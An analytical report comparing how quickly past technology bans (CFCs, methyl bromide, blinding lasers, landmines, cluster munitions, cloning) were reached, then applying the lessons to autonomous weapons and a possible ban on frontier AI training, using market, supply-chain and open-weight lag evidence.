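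Users resisted as well. The United States used almost 40 per cent of the world's methyl bromide in 1991, about half of it on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Growers feared losing sales to foreign competitors, especially China, and the US government took their side. Car makers, by contrast, had helped to create a market for the new refrigerants. Counting producers misses this difference, because a few firms may supply thousands of well-organised customers with their own reasons to oppose a ban.

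Methyl bromide took longer to phase out than CFCs, even going by the official deadlines. Members of the protocol first agreed to limit CFCs in 1987 and later set a 1996 deadline for industrial countries to end their use, a gap of nine years. They first agreed to limit methyl bromide in 1992 and later set a 2005 deadline for the same countries, a gap of 13 years. Exemptions then delayed the end of methyl bromide further. A country could keep using a CFC only if the use was "critical for health, safety or the functioning of society", whereas to keep using methyl bromide, its government needed only to find that going without would cause a significant market disruption.

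The technical committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses. The United States still asked for exemptions in 2003, and warned other members that a refusal could break up the domestic coalition that supported its participation in international bodies. The other members reluctantly allowed nearly 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005. By 2009 the United States accounted for over 90 per cent of all exemptions. Measuring only the time to adoption or entry into force would leave out this delay.

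Gareau concludes that the CFC phase-out succeeded largely because it suited the biggest producers, and that governments should be wary of treating it as a model. The halons used in fire extinguishers complicate his argument, because they show that a ban can be cheap even when nobody has a new product to sell. Experts at first proposed only a 60 per cent cut because the available substitutes were imperfect, but production ended by 1993, before chemical alternatives were fully on the market. Users could draw on large existing stocks and waste less, since they had been releasing most of the gas without putting out any fires.

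With lasers, the American government's change of policy mattered more than any company's. Officials had reason to think their own troops would be safer if nobody had the weapon. Concentration seems to help a ban when the leading firm or state expects to gain from it, and to hinder it otherwise.

### Verification when cheating pays

The bans did not arrive in order of how easy they were to verify, which suggests that not every ban needed good verification. Cloning was the fastest case, and lasers came second when timed from the proposal, ahead of CFCs, which were the easiest to monitor.

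Verification may matter only when a cheat would gain something at the other members' expense. Cloning and blinding lasers fit this idea because a cheat would gain little from either. CFCs also fit, because a secret producer could undercut firms selling the legal substitutes, and the negotiators included reporting duties and trade restrictions from the start.

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are harder to explain. A hidden stockpile could be useful in a war, and neither treaty has inspectors, yet governments adopted each one within 18 months of failed talks in the CCW. The most likely reason is that the armies most members worried about had not joined, so verifying compliance among the members would not have made them much safer.

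Verification ought to matter most when armed rivals try to give up, together, a weapon they all value and could easily hide. None of the six cases fits that description, so the importance of verification remains plausible but nearly untested here. The cases do offer some evidence that verification affects what a ban covers. The laser negotiators, for example, left production out of the ban partly because they had no time to negotiate inspections.

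### Attention affects timing more than outcome

Public attention does not reliably predict whether a ban succeeds. Nearly everyone had heard of cloning when UN members began negotiating on it, but they produced no treaty. Countries did ban blinding laser weapons, which had drawn only modest attention, and the Council of Europe adopted its rule on heritable editing almost two decades before CRISPR made the subject headline news.

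Attention explains the dates better. The final CFC talks opened 19 months after scientists reported the ozone hole, and the cloning protocol came nine months after Dolly was announced. Norway held its first meeting on cluster munitions about half a year after the war in Lebanon. The Pentagon gave up blinding lasers less than four months after Human Rights Watch exposed its programmes.

Some public outcries led to no treaty, including those over cluster munitions in Lebanon in 1978 and He Jiankui's edited babies in 2018. When an outcry did lead to a treaty, governments usually had a suitable forum and a group of states ready to act. This suggests a shock can speed up a ban that governments are already close to accepting, but can't do much for one that important governments still oppose.

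The link between alarming events and bans may be weaker than it looks. Alarming events involving controversial technologies make the news fairly often, so anyone who searches the two years before a treaty will probably find one. A proper test would start from the events and count how many led to a ban.

### Who can block a ban, and where it draws the line

Landmines give the clearest evidence that the choice of forum affects how quickly a ban arrives. A conference outside the CCW adopted a complete ban only sixteen months after CCW members had failed to agree on one. The weapon and the harm it did had hardly changed in that time, but opponents could no longer veto a ban. However, the main opponents stayed outside the resulting treaty.

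Cluster munitions show the same pattern less clearly because several things changed between the failed attempt to ban them in the 1970s and the successful one in 2008. Negotiations moved to a different forum, public attention grew, campaigners organised, and the landmine treaty provided a model. Any of these changes could explain why the later attempt succeeded.

A ban can pass under a consensus rule, as the one on blinding lasers did, and majority voting doesn't guarantee success. Other UN members could have outvoted Britain on cloning, but they couldn't have made it join a treaty. Voting helps most when a few governments are blocking something the rest already want, and on cloning the rest wanted two different things.

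The two cloning cases also suggest that a clear line doesn't always make agreement easier. The Council of Europe finished quickly partly because it left "human being" undefined. Leaving the term undefined no longer worked at the UN, where delegates argued mainly about whether to ban research cloning. Vague wording can speed up a treaty if negotiators agree about the central case and don't much care about the borderline ones. It is riskier in weapons treaties, because a government that gives up a weapon will want to know whether its rivals have given up the same thing.

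### Autonomous weapons

Almost every factor works against a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already use some of these weapons and expect others to be valuable, breaches would be hard to detect, and governments disagree about what a ban should cover. CCW members have discussed the weapons since 2014 under the consensus rule.

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They found that the newer campaign had copied much of what worked before. Human Rights Watch supported it, it had educated diplomats, and by 2020 it included 160 organisations in 66 countries. They thought its main weaknesses were its arguments and its institutional strategy.

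Blinding lasers and landmines cause injuries that anyone can recognise, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, and it leaves no characteristic wound. Campaigners argued mainly that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, an objection that better technology might overcome. The phrase "killer robots" caught the public's attention, but it also made the weapons sound like science fiction, an association that had earlier slowed the campaign against lasers.

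Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. They also wanted campaigners to ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control, since that would avoid having to define a banned category. They suggested pressing CCW members to decide by majority vote, which the convention itself does not rule out. They advised staying in the CCW for the time being. Only 30 of its members then supported a ban, and no influential government was leading the effort as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions.

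By the CCW's review conference in November 2026, support had grown considerably. Jurist reported that the campaign counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. Those states could have won a two-thirds vote among the CCW's 128 members if all 98 belong to it and would have voted in favour, but no such vote took place.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the week. He favours a treaty, but his account of the wording is detailed. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the important parts were in square brackets, with weaker alternatives beside them. Norway and its partners had deliberately avoided this practice when they drafted the cluster munitions treaty.

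On Friday the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a text that would have let them "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By 3:30 the text used "elaborate" instead and no longer included the prohibitions.

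The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. Members will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, and any of them can block that decision. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

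The number of supporters had roughly tripled since 2020, though the two counts are not strictly comparable because the later one includes states that are only open to binding rules. Wider support was still not enough under a rule that let two major military powers block agreement. This strengthens Rosert and Sauer's case for voting. But a vote could not oblige either power to join the resulting treaty, so the likely result would be a ban like the one on landmines.

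Autonomous weapons are also the only one of the six cases in which scholars made their predictions beforehand. Crootof in 2015 and Watts in 2016 both expected states to resist specific rules, and so far they have been right. But any proposed arms treaty is fairly likely to deadlock, so these correct predictions only modestly support their lists of traits.

### What six cases can establish

Six technologies are too few to test seven factors reliably, because a factor may fit the cases by chance. If three bans were fast and three slow, and each factor were assigned to each case by coin toss, a single factor would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching the pattern exactly. The chance that at least one of the seven would match is about 10 per cent. Researchers often allow one exception, and if a factor only has to fit at least five of the six cases, that chance rises to about 56 per cent.

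Hindsight also biases the scores. The Pentagon official who said there was no military need for blinding spoke after the Pentagon had changed its policy. CFC substitutes look more obvious now than they did in 1986. Ideally, someone who did not know the outcomes would score the cases from documents written before the talks, but that is hardly possible with cases this famous.

The choice of cases is another problem because all six technologies ended up with at least a regional ban. Many others never attracted a serious campaign. Rosert and Sauer mention depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing ammunition. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch paid it little attention, and no treaty talks followed. A study limited to well-known bans can't show how often a technology with favourable scores gets no ban.

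The factors also influence one another. Alarm about ozone depletion made regulation likely, which gave DuPont a reason to develop substitutes. A campaign can make a weapon look less useful, and if the weapon's main holders refuse a ban, the other governments may move to a forum with a different voting rule. The cases are not independent either, because the landmine treaty served as a model for the cluster munitions treaty. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their comparison of three campaigns cannot establish which elements mattered most.

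A small sample is better for disproving general rules than for measuring average effects, because one clear exception can disprove a rule. Europe's cloning ban shows that a fast ban does not need concentrated production or reliable verification. The laser ban shows that governments can agree by consensus, and the UN cloning case shows that alarm and majority voting together may not produce a ban. These findings hold however the time to a ban is measured, and none depends on the more doubtful scores.

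The link between low cost and speed is less secure, but it survives most changes in how the time is measured. If the first laser proposal is dated to 1986 instead of 1994, the laser ban took nine years, still much less than the landmine ban. The link is weaker on the warning clock. If Sweden first raised the problem in 1973, as Arkin says, the laser ban took 25 years and the landmine ban about 26. The link disappears on the negotiation clock, because the longest talks produced the low-cost ban on heritable editing. Low cost seems to shorten the wait before serious talks begin, but not the talks themselves.

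Rescoring CFCs as costly to give up would weaken the comparison more. The remaining fast bans all concerned technologies that almost nobody was using yet, so we couldn't tell whether they came quickly because the technologies cost little to give up or because the bans came early in their development. The conclusion about concentration is even more fragile, because most of its evidence comes from two kinds of chemical under a single treaty.

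## Treaty statistics and experiments

A factor is much less likely to match the outcomes by chance across a hundred or more treaties than across six cases. In experiments, researchers randomly assign participants to conditions, so a difference in results probably comes from those conditions. However, few of the available studies concern technology bans, and most of the experiments do not measure time.

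### How long negotiations take

In *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) complained that hardly anyone had collected data on how states negotiate treaties. They introduced a database of 170 agreements on various subjects that records how long the talks took, who made the first proposal and how many states negotiated.

*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) analysed how long negotiations took for 168 agreements. When an intergovernmental organisation such as the United Nations made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. The Council of Europe's quick protocol on cloning seems to fit the finding on other subjects. The weapons cases cannot test the security finding, because their first proposals came from governments and the ICRC, which is not an intergovernmental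 organisation. The pattern may also reflect which subjects these organisations take up, since governments might propose the easy weapons treaties themselves and leave the hard ones to the organisations.

An expiry date has a clearer link with speed. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. A likely reason is that governments have more to gain from holding out for better terms when those terms will last indefinitely.

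This suggests governments could agree on a moratorium faster than on a permanent ban. But they may put end dates mainly on agreements that were already easy to reach, in which case adding an end date to a contentious ban would not halve the negotiating time. Temporary bans can also fail at renewal, as the five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons did.

Negotiations also seem to take longer when more countries take part. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose found this pattern in a study of 88 regional trade agreements. World trade talks show the same trend. According to VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, about twenty countries finished the first round in 1947 in less than a year, while the Doha round, with over 150 members, was still unfinished after ten years.

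The landmine and cluster munitions treaties do not fit this pattern, since more than a hundred states completed each of them in 15 months or less. Those states agreed on the goal, and no single state could block the result. A large group may be slow mainly when its members disagree about the goal and each has a veto.

### Talks that never begin

Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, expected trade talks to last longer when countries' starting positions were further apart. They examined 198 negotiations since 1990 and inferred each country's position from the trade agreements it had already signed. They first estimated which countries would open talks, and then how long the talks would last.

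Countries were less likely to start talks when their starting positions were further apart, but the distance had no effect on how long the talks lasted. This finding is the best statistical support for the pattern in the six cases, where most of the delay came before the final negotiation opened.

Lechner and Wüthrich also found that democracies finished negotiating trade agreements sooner than autocracies, unless the planned agreement went well beyond what they had accepted before. Democratic leaders became reluctant when it required them to go further on about 19 per cent or more of their usual terms. A ban on a new technology would probably exceed that threshold, though a ban usually offers exporters nothing to match the new markets they gain from a trade agreement.

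Most datasets are built from existing treaties, which can hide the effect a researcher is looking for. Suppose governments consider banning ten technologies that are easy to give up and ten that are hard to give up. They negotiate each of the ten easy bans in two years. Opponents block negotiations on eight of the hard bans, and the other two also take two years. In a sample of completed treaties, the easy and hard bans would look equally fast.

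Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* avoids part of this problem by listing all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. Researchers can use it to compare proposals that succeeded with proposals that failed. But the list omits treaties that nobody proposed, and if governments do not propose bans they consider hopeless, it will still make bans look easier than they are.

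### From signature to ratification

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden maintains a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817, which it first released in June 2024, according to its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and graduate students spent two days analysing it. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, one team (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues) used the database's 128 agreements to study the ratification gap, meaning the states that have signed a treaty but not ratified it.

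The gap between signing and ratifying was large for only a few agreements. Among signatories, 28 per cent had not ratified the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, 27 per cent had not ratified the Outer Space Treaty, and 25 per cent (33 states) had not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales. The team notes that UN records give different figures. In those records, the gap is 21 of 95 signatories (22 per cent) for the nuclear ban and 25 of 143 (17 per cent) for the Arms Trade Treaty.

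The team then tested whether the gap depended on how many verification mechanisms an agreement had, whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it was between two states or many. None of these had a statistically significant link with the gap. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak.

This is weak evidence that a treaty's design does not matter. If most agreements have almost no gap, there is little variation for any factor to explain. The measure also does not account for time, so a state that ratified after twenty years counts the same as one that ratified after twenty days. It excludes states that never signed, so Russia's absence from the Mine Ban Treaty does not widen that treaty's gap.

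Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the main obstacle, but they say their statistics cannot show this, so they rely on individual cases. In the United States, for example, ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which in 1999 rejected a ban on nuclear tests.

A longer study, *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024), measured how long states took to ratify treaties from 1976 to 2020 and reached a different conclusion about design. States were slower to ratify treaties that imposed strong obligations, but quicker to ratify those that had precise rules or delegated tasks such as settling disputes to another body. States with active rivals were slower. Both studies' results can be true, because a design can delay ratification by a few years without preventing it. The longer study is more relevant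 to the question of speed because it measures delay.

*State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas, 2023) also found that states facing danger from their neighbours joined the CCW and the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions later or not at all. Democracies joined sooner, as did states in regions where many others had already joined. The study used survival analysis, which estimates how likely a state is to join at each point if it has not yet done so, and can therefore include states that never joined. Insecurity also led governments that feared Russia to leave the landmine treaty in 2025, but studies of joining leave out such departures.

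Outside arms control, there is little evidence that stricter treaties attract fewer members. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* examined more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950 and found that neither specific obligations nor monitoring and enforcement had a significant effect on how many states ratified.

The Uppsala data also support the finding that governments often agree without inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), by a second team from the April event, sorts the same 128 agreements by oversight. In the strongest form, an independent body checks compliance. In the next, states report on themselves, and in the weakest they only consult one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight, the largest of the four groups.

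States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues infer that rivals conclude such agreements only when they trust each other somewhat and also feel highly vulnerable. That is plausible, but they did not measure trust. A list of completed agreements also can't show how many talks collapsed because the parties could not agree on inspections.

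### A game with a dangerous threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg ran experiments on an earlier stage, when countries decide whether to act together against a shared danger. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. The instructions did not mention the climate.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint project. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each, and students kept whatever they did not spend. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every player lost a large sum, €15 in the basic version. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody went home owing money.

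In that version the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. Buying 15 chips costs a player €6. If everyone does so, each keeps €5 and receives €7.50 from the project, for a total of €12.50. If one player gives nothing while the other nine give 15 each, that player keeps the whole €11 and receives €6.75. But the missing share leaves the group below the threshold, so the player loses €15 and ends up with €2.75. A player therefore earns less by free riding if the others are contributing.

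In other groups, a computerised wheel picked a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed, so only 200 chips guaranteed safety. Close to that total, a €1 chip returned 20 cents to its buyer, with 5 cents coming from the project and 15 cents from cutting the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point. The ten players together gained €2 from the same chip, but each player did better by leaving the purchase to someone else, so the game was again a prisoner's dilemma.

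Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether students knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| What players knew in advance | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
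| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| Size of loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

When the threshold was known, 90 per cent of groups succeeded, and the other two failed because one player in each gave far less than promised. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold succeeded. Sixteen contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

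In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups can tolerate a little uncertainty about the threshold but not much. This is because, under the payoffs above, a €1 chip reduces the risk enough to pay for itself only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips. Even a very uncertain threshold is better than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews later experiments.

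### Students and governments

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that uncertainty about the threshold caused the collapse in these groups. Governments might not behave the same way. The students were anonymous equals who decided once and could not punish anyone. Governments face unequal costs and answer to voters and industries, which could make cooperation harder, but they can also negotiate for years, revise a treaty and penalise outsiders.

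The Montreal Protocol shows how much those extra options matter. Its negotiators succeeded without knowing of any precise level of CFCs at which disaster would begin. Barrett and Dannenberg say that trade restrictions like the protocol's can replace a known threshold. Their second example is the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, whose technical standards for oil tankers became more worthwhile to adopt as more countries adopted them.

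Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation in the laboratory, but talks on CFCs stalled in the early 1980s as scientists lowered their estimates of the damage to the ozone layer. The lower estimates made some governments doubt that the harm was worth preventing. Students had no reason for such doubt, because even the smallest possible loss in the game, €10, was well above the €5.25 a player could gain by contributing nothing.

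The games provide little evidence about how many years a ban takes, because each group succeeded or failed in a single session. They also have little bearing on cloning or blinding lasers, where nobody feared that the world would cross a threshold together.

### Changing minds about weapons

Survey experiments test salience and stigma more directly. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. Most of these studies ask whether people would support using a weapon, which is not quite the same as wanting to ban it.

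Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* summarises an experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin. They showed Americans hypothetical military strikes and varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. People preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if the chance of success was somewhat lower. The type of weapon still affected their answers when expected deaths and the chance of success were the same. This supports Price's view that a weapon can carry a stigma independent of the damage it does.

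In experiments that the War Prevention Initiative describes, reading graphic information about the effects of attacking a city also made people less willing to support a nuclear strike. Rosert's history of napalm is consistent with this finding. The threat of retaliation reduced support too, so the experiments provide evidence for both sides of the debate over whether stigma or fear restrains armies.

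Military arguments can weaken public opposition to a weapon. An earlier survey had found that Americans opposed autonomous weapons. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) reports an experiment in which support rose when the weapons were described as more effective than the alternatives or as a way to protect American troops. An early poll showing opposition to a weapon may therefore poorly predict opinion after its defenders have made their case.

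Such reactions also occur outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

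These experiments measure what people think minutes after reading a few sentences, so they cannot show how long the change lasts or whether a government would act on it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, which surveyed 1,219 Americans, starts from a case where the government went against public opinion. It describes the American public as largely in favour of nuclear disarmament, yet since 2017 the US government has tried to discredit the treaty that would require it.

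## Market evidence on frontier AI: substitutes and industry concentration

The earlier bans tended to come soonest where the technology's holders had little to lose, and frontier AI has become valuable quickly. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year before. When DuPont accepted a global limit on CFCs, it was selling about $600 million of them a year. Adjusted for inflation, Anthropic now takes in that much in less than two weeks.

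### What the holders would give up

The revenue figures come from documents Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers who were paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Anthropic has also signed leases and purchase commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and data centres. Spread evenly over two decades, these commitments would take about two thirds of the company's revenue at the third-quarter rate, before staff costs.

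Anthropic's business is less secure than its size suggests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June, according to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*.

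Customers' gains are harder to estimate. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 per cent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. This figure leaves out any new products AI helped them make, but it suggests that many firms are paying partly for what they expect AI to do later.

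Armed forces want the technology too. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced it would no longer depend on a single AI supplier, because it wanted a range of systems that would give its forces "true decision superiority". A Pentagon official could say that the armed forces had no need for blinding lasers, but nobody in a comparable post is likely to say that about frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same month that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He has a commercial interest in that being true, but the Pentagon's buying plans are consistent with his claim.

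### Three bans with different costs

How much of this a ban would take away depends on what it forbids. A ban on all frontier training would stop companies from developing any model more capable than today's. A narrower ban would stop them only from building superintelligence. The narrowest would forbid only particular uses, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

| Ban on | What holders would lose | Nearest substitute | Where the substitute falls short |
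|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier training | Every model better than today's | Today's models and specialised ones | A rival that keeps training pulls ahead |
| Superintelligence | A product that nobody has yet | Everything below that level | Nobody can say exactly where the level lies |
| Particular uses | One use of a model that has many others | The same model with safeguards | Users can remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded |

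### Could today's models serve as dazzlers?

Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because they could keep lasers that dazzle. A ban on frontier training would similarly leave every existing model in use, and the best evidence that these models would be a tolerable substitute comes from a developer. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it would expect major changes in the world even if models never improved again. It also said that a firm of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and that most of the economy has hardly begun to use existing models. The Bain survey is consistent with this if firms are saving little because they have not yet learned to use the models they have.

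Specialised models could fill some of the remaining gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will hand more of their repetitive work to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and that this success will draw investment into efficient models built for a single field. On this view, a customer who lost access to a frontier model would still have a good tool, though a less capable one.

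The opposing argument is that a general-purpose technology has no substitute when each new version is worth more than the last, because older versions can't do some of the tasks the new one can. Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, even though open models have improved, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Anthropic gives each new model the same test of speeding up a small training program. In May 2025 its model made the program run three times as fast, and by April 2026 a later model made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

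That test also shows why the next version of a model might be worth more than its own sales. Unlike refrigerants, better models speed up work on their successors, so giving up one also means giving up the others it would have helped to build.

Both arguments are sound, but for different uses. An accountant or a translator would find today's model just as useful a year into a ban as at the start. In war, computer security and competition between firms, much of a model's value comes from being better than the other side's. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. A defender with last year's model could be helpless against an attacker with a newer one. A dazzler, by contrast, still stops an enemy from aiming even if that enemy has a more powerful laser.

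This second kind of loss, falling behind, arises only if someone else keeps training. If every developer stopped, existing models would be a fair substitute for new ones, even in military use. How much a country would lose from a training ban therefore depends heavily on whether it can believe that the others have stopped.

A universal ban would still have one large drawback. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, and today's models could not achieve this, delay would lead to preventable deaths, whatever rivals did. The ban on blinding lasers did not have this drawback, because nobody expected better blinding lasers to cure disease.

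### Superintelligence and particular uses

A ban on superintelligence looks much cheaper because nobody has built it or earns money from it. Similarly, nobody had cloned a person when the Council of Europe banned human cloning. Companies could keep selling their models and even improve them up to the ban's limit.

Investors in frontier AI companies are paying for future revenue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, a critic of the industry, notes that Anthropic has spoken of a potential market of $30 trillion. Today's models could hardly win a market that large, so a ban that took away no current revenue could still wipe out much of the value shareholders think their shares have. It is impossible to tell how much, because companies do not say which part of their forecasts depends on superintelligence.

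Defining the limit is a bigger difficulty. Since 2023 Anthropic has tried to define levels of capability at which it would need stronger safeguards. When it revised its policy in February 2026, it admitted that the levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available.

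Governments trying to define superintelligence would have the same trouble, with higher stakes. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that did not know where the danger began failed to cooperate, even though they agreed on what they wanted to avoid. Governments could allow for this uncertainty by setting the limit well below any plausible danger point, but they would then give up nearly as much as they would under a ban on all frontier training.

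Bans on particular uses avoid this problem, since the same model remains available for everything else. Anthropic has blocked some requests related to chemical and biological weapons since May 2025, at a cost it calls reasonable. Few paying customers want that kind of help. Scharre and Lamberth think that states could prohibit specific military uses of AI, but that a ban on all of them is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available and has countless civilian uses. The history of other weapons suggests that states would fairly easily give up uses their armies hardly want, but would resist giving up those that promise to win battles.

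### A narrow supply chain

The supply chain behind frontier models is most concentrated at its start. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that factories use to print the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light.

| Layer | Leading companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | One supplier |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan, well ahead of Samsung and China's SMIC | One dominant maker |
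| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei | One leader with several rivals |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | A few very large owners and many small ones |
| Closed frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI | About four developers |
| Open-weight models | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Amazon and others | Many developers |

Interconnects also counts four substantial providers of closed models, compared with far more providers of open ones. The industry at the top of the table is more concentrated than CFC production was in 1986. A few governments, mainly those of the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands, have authority over nearly all the companies in the first three layers.

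Scharre and Lamberth would count this in favour of a ban, because fewer states have to agree. Vermeer finds that governments can control equipment and materials far more easily than information. Dozens of countries could have made nuclear weapons, but only ten have done so, partly because other countries could watch and restrict the materials. He thinks similar arrangements might suit AI if it remains dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor.

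Export controls partly show how well a government can use this position. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the limits several times. American prosecutors have brought several cases against people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips there, so some restricted chips still get through. These cases cover only smugglers who were caught, so they are little help in estimating the total. They also don't show that smuggled chips trained any leading Chinese model, because companies there also buy permitted chips, make their own and rent computers abroad. A ban that the Chinese government supported would face a different smuggling problem from one aimed against it.

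### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are information, so Vermeer's warning applies to them. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot get the copies back.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on the index he used, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

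Other measures give a longer lag.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

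The last two rows are reasons for some caution about the first. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may overstate how well open-weight models perform. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the plausible range for the true lag.

Even a lag of ten months would be short compared with the time most bans have taken. A lag this short would make a training ban easier for users to accept, because good models would remain available at low prices. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Willison lists the model's price as half that of Claude Opus 5.5. But a ban on particular uses would become harder to enforce, because it would have to reach everyone with a copy of a model instead of a few companies that can refuse a request.

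Open weights have not yet spread the ability to train such models nearly as widely as the ability to run them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July, because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko suggests that publishing the weights made commercial sense because other organisations could then run the model on their own machines. Concentration therefore still favours a ban on training, at least while the most capable models need very large data centres.

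### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to unilaterally pause the development and deployment of its models if they were about to reach a new level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

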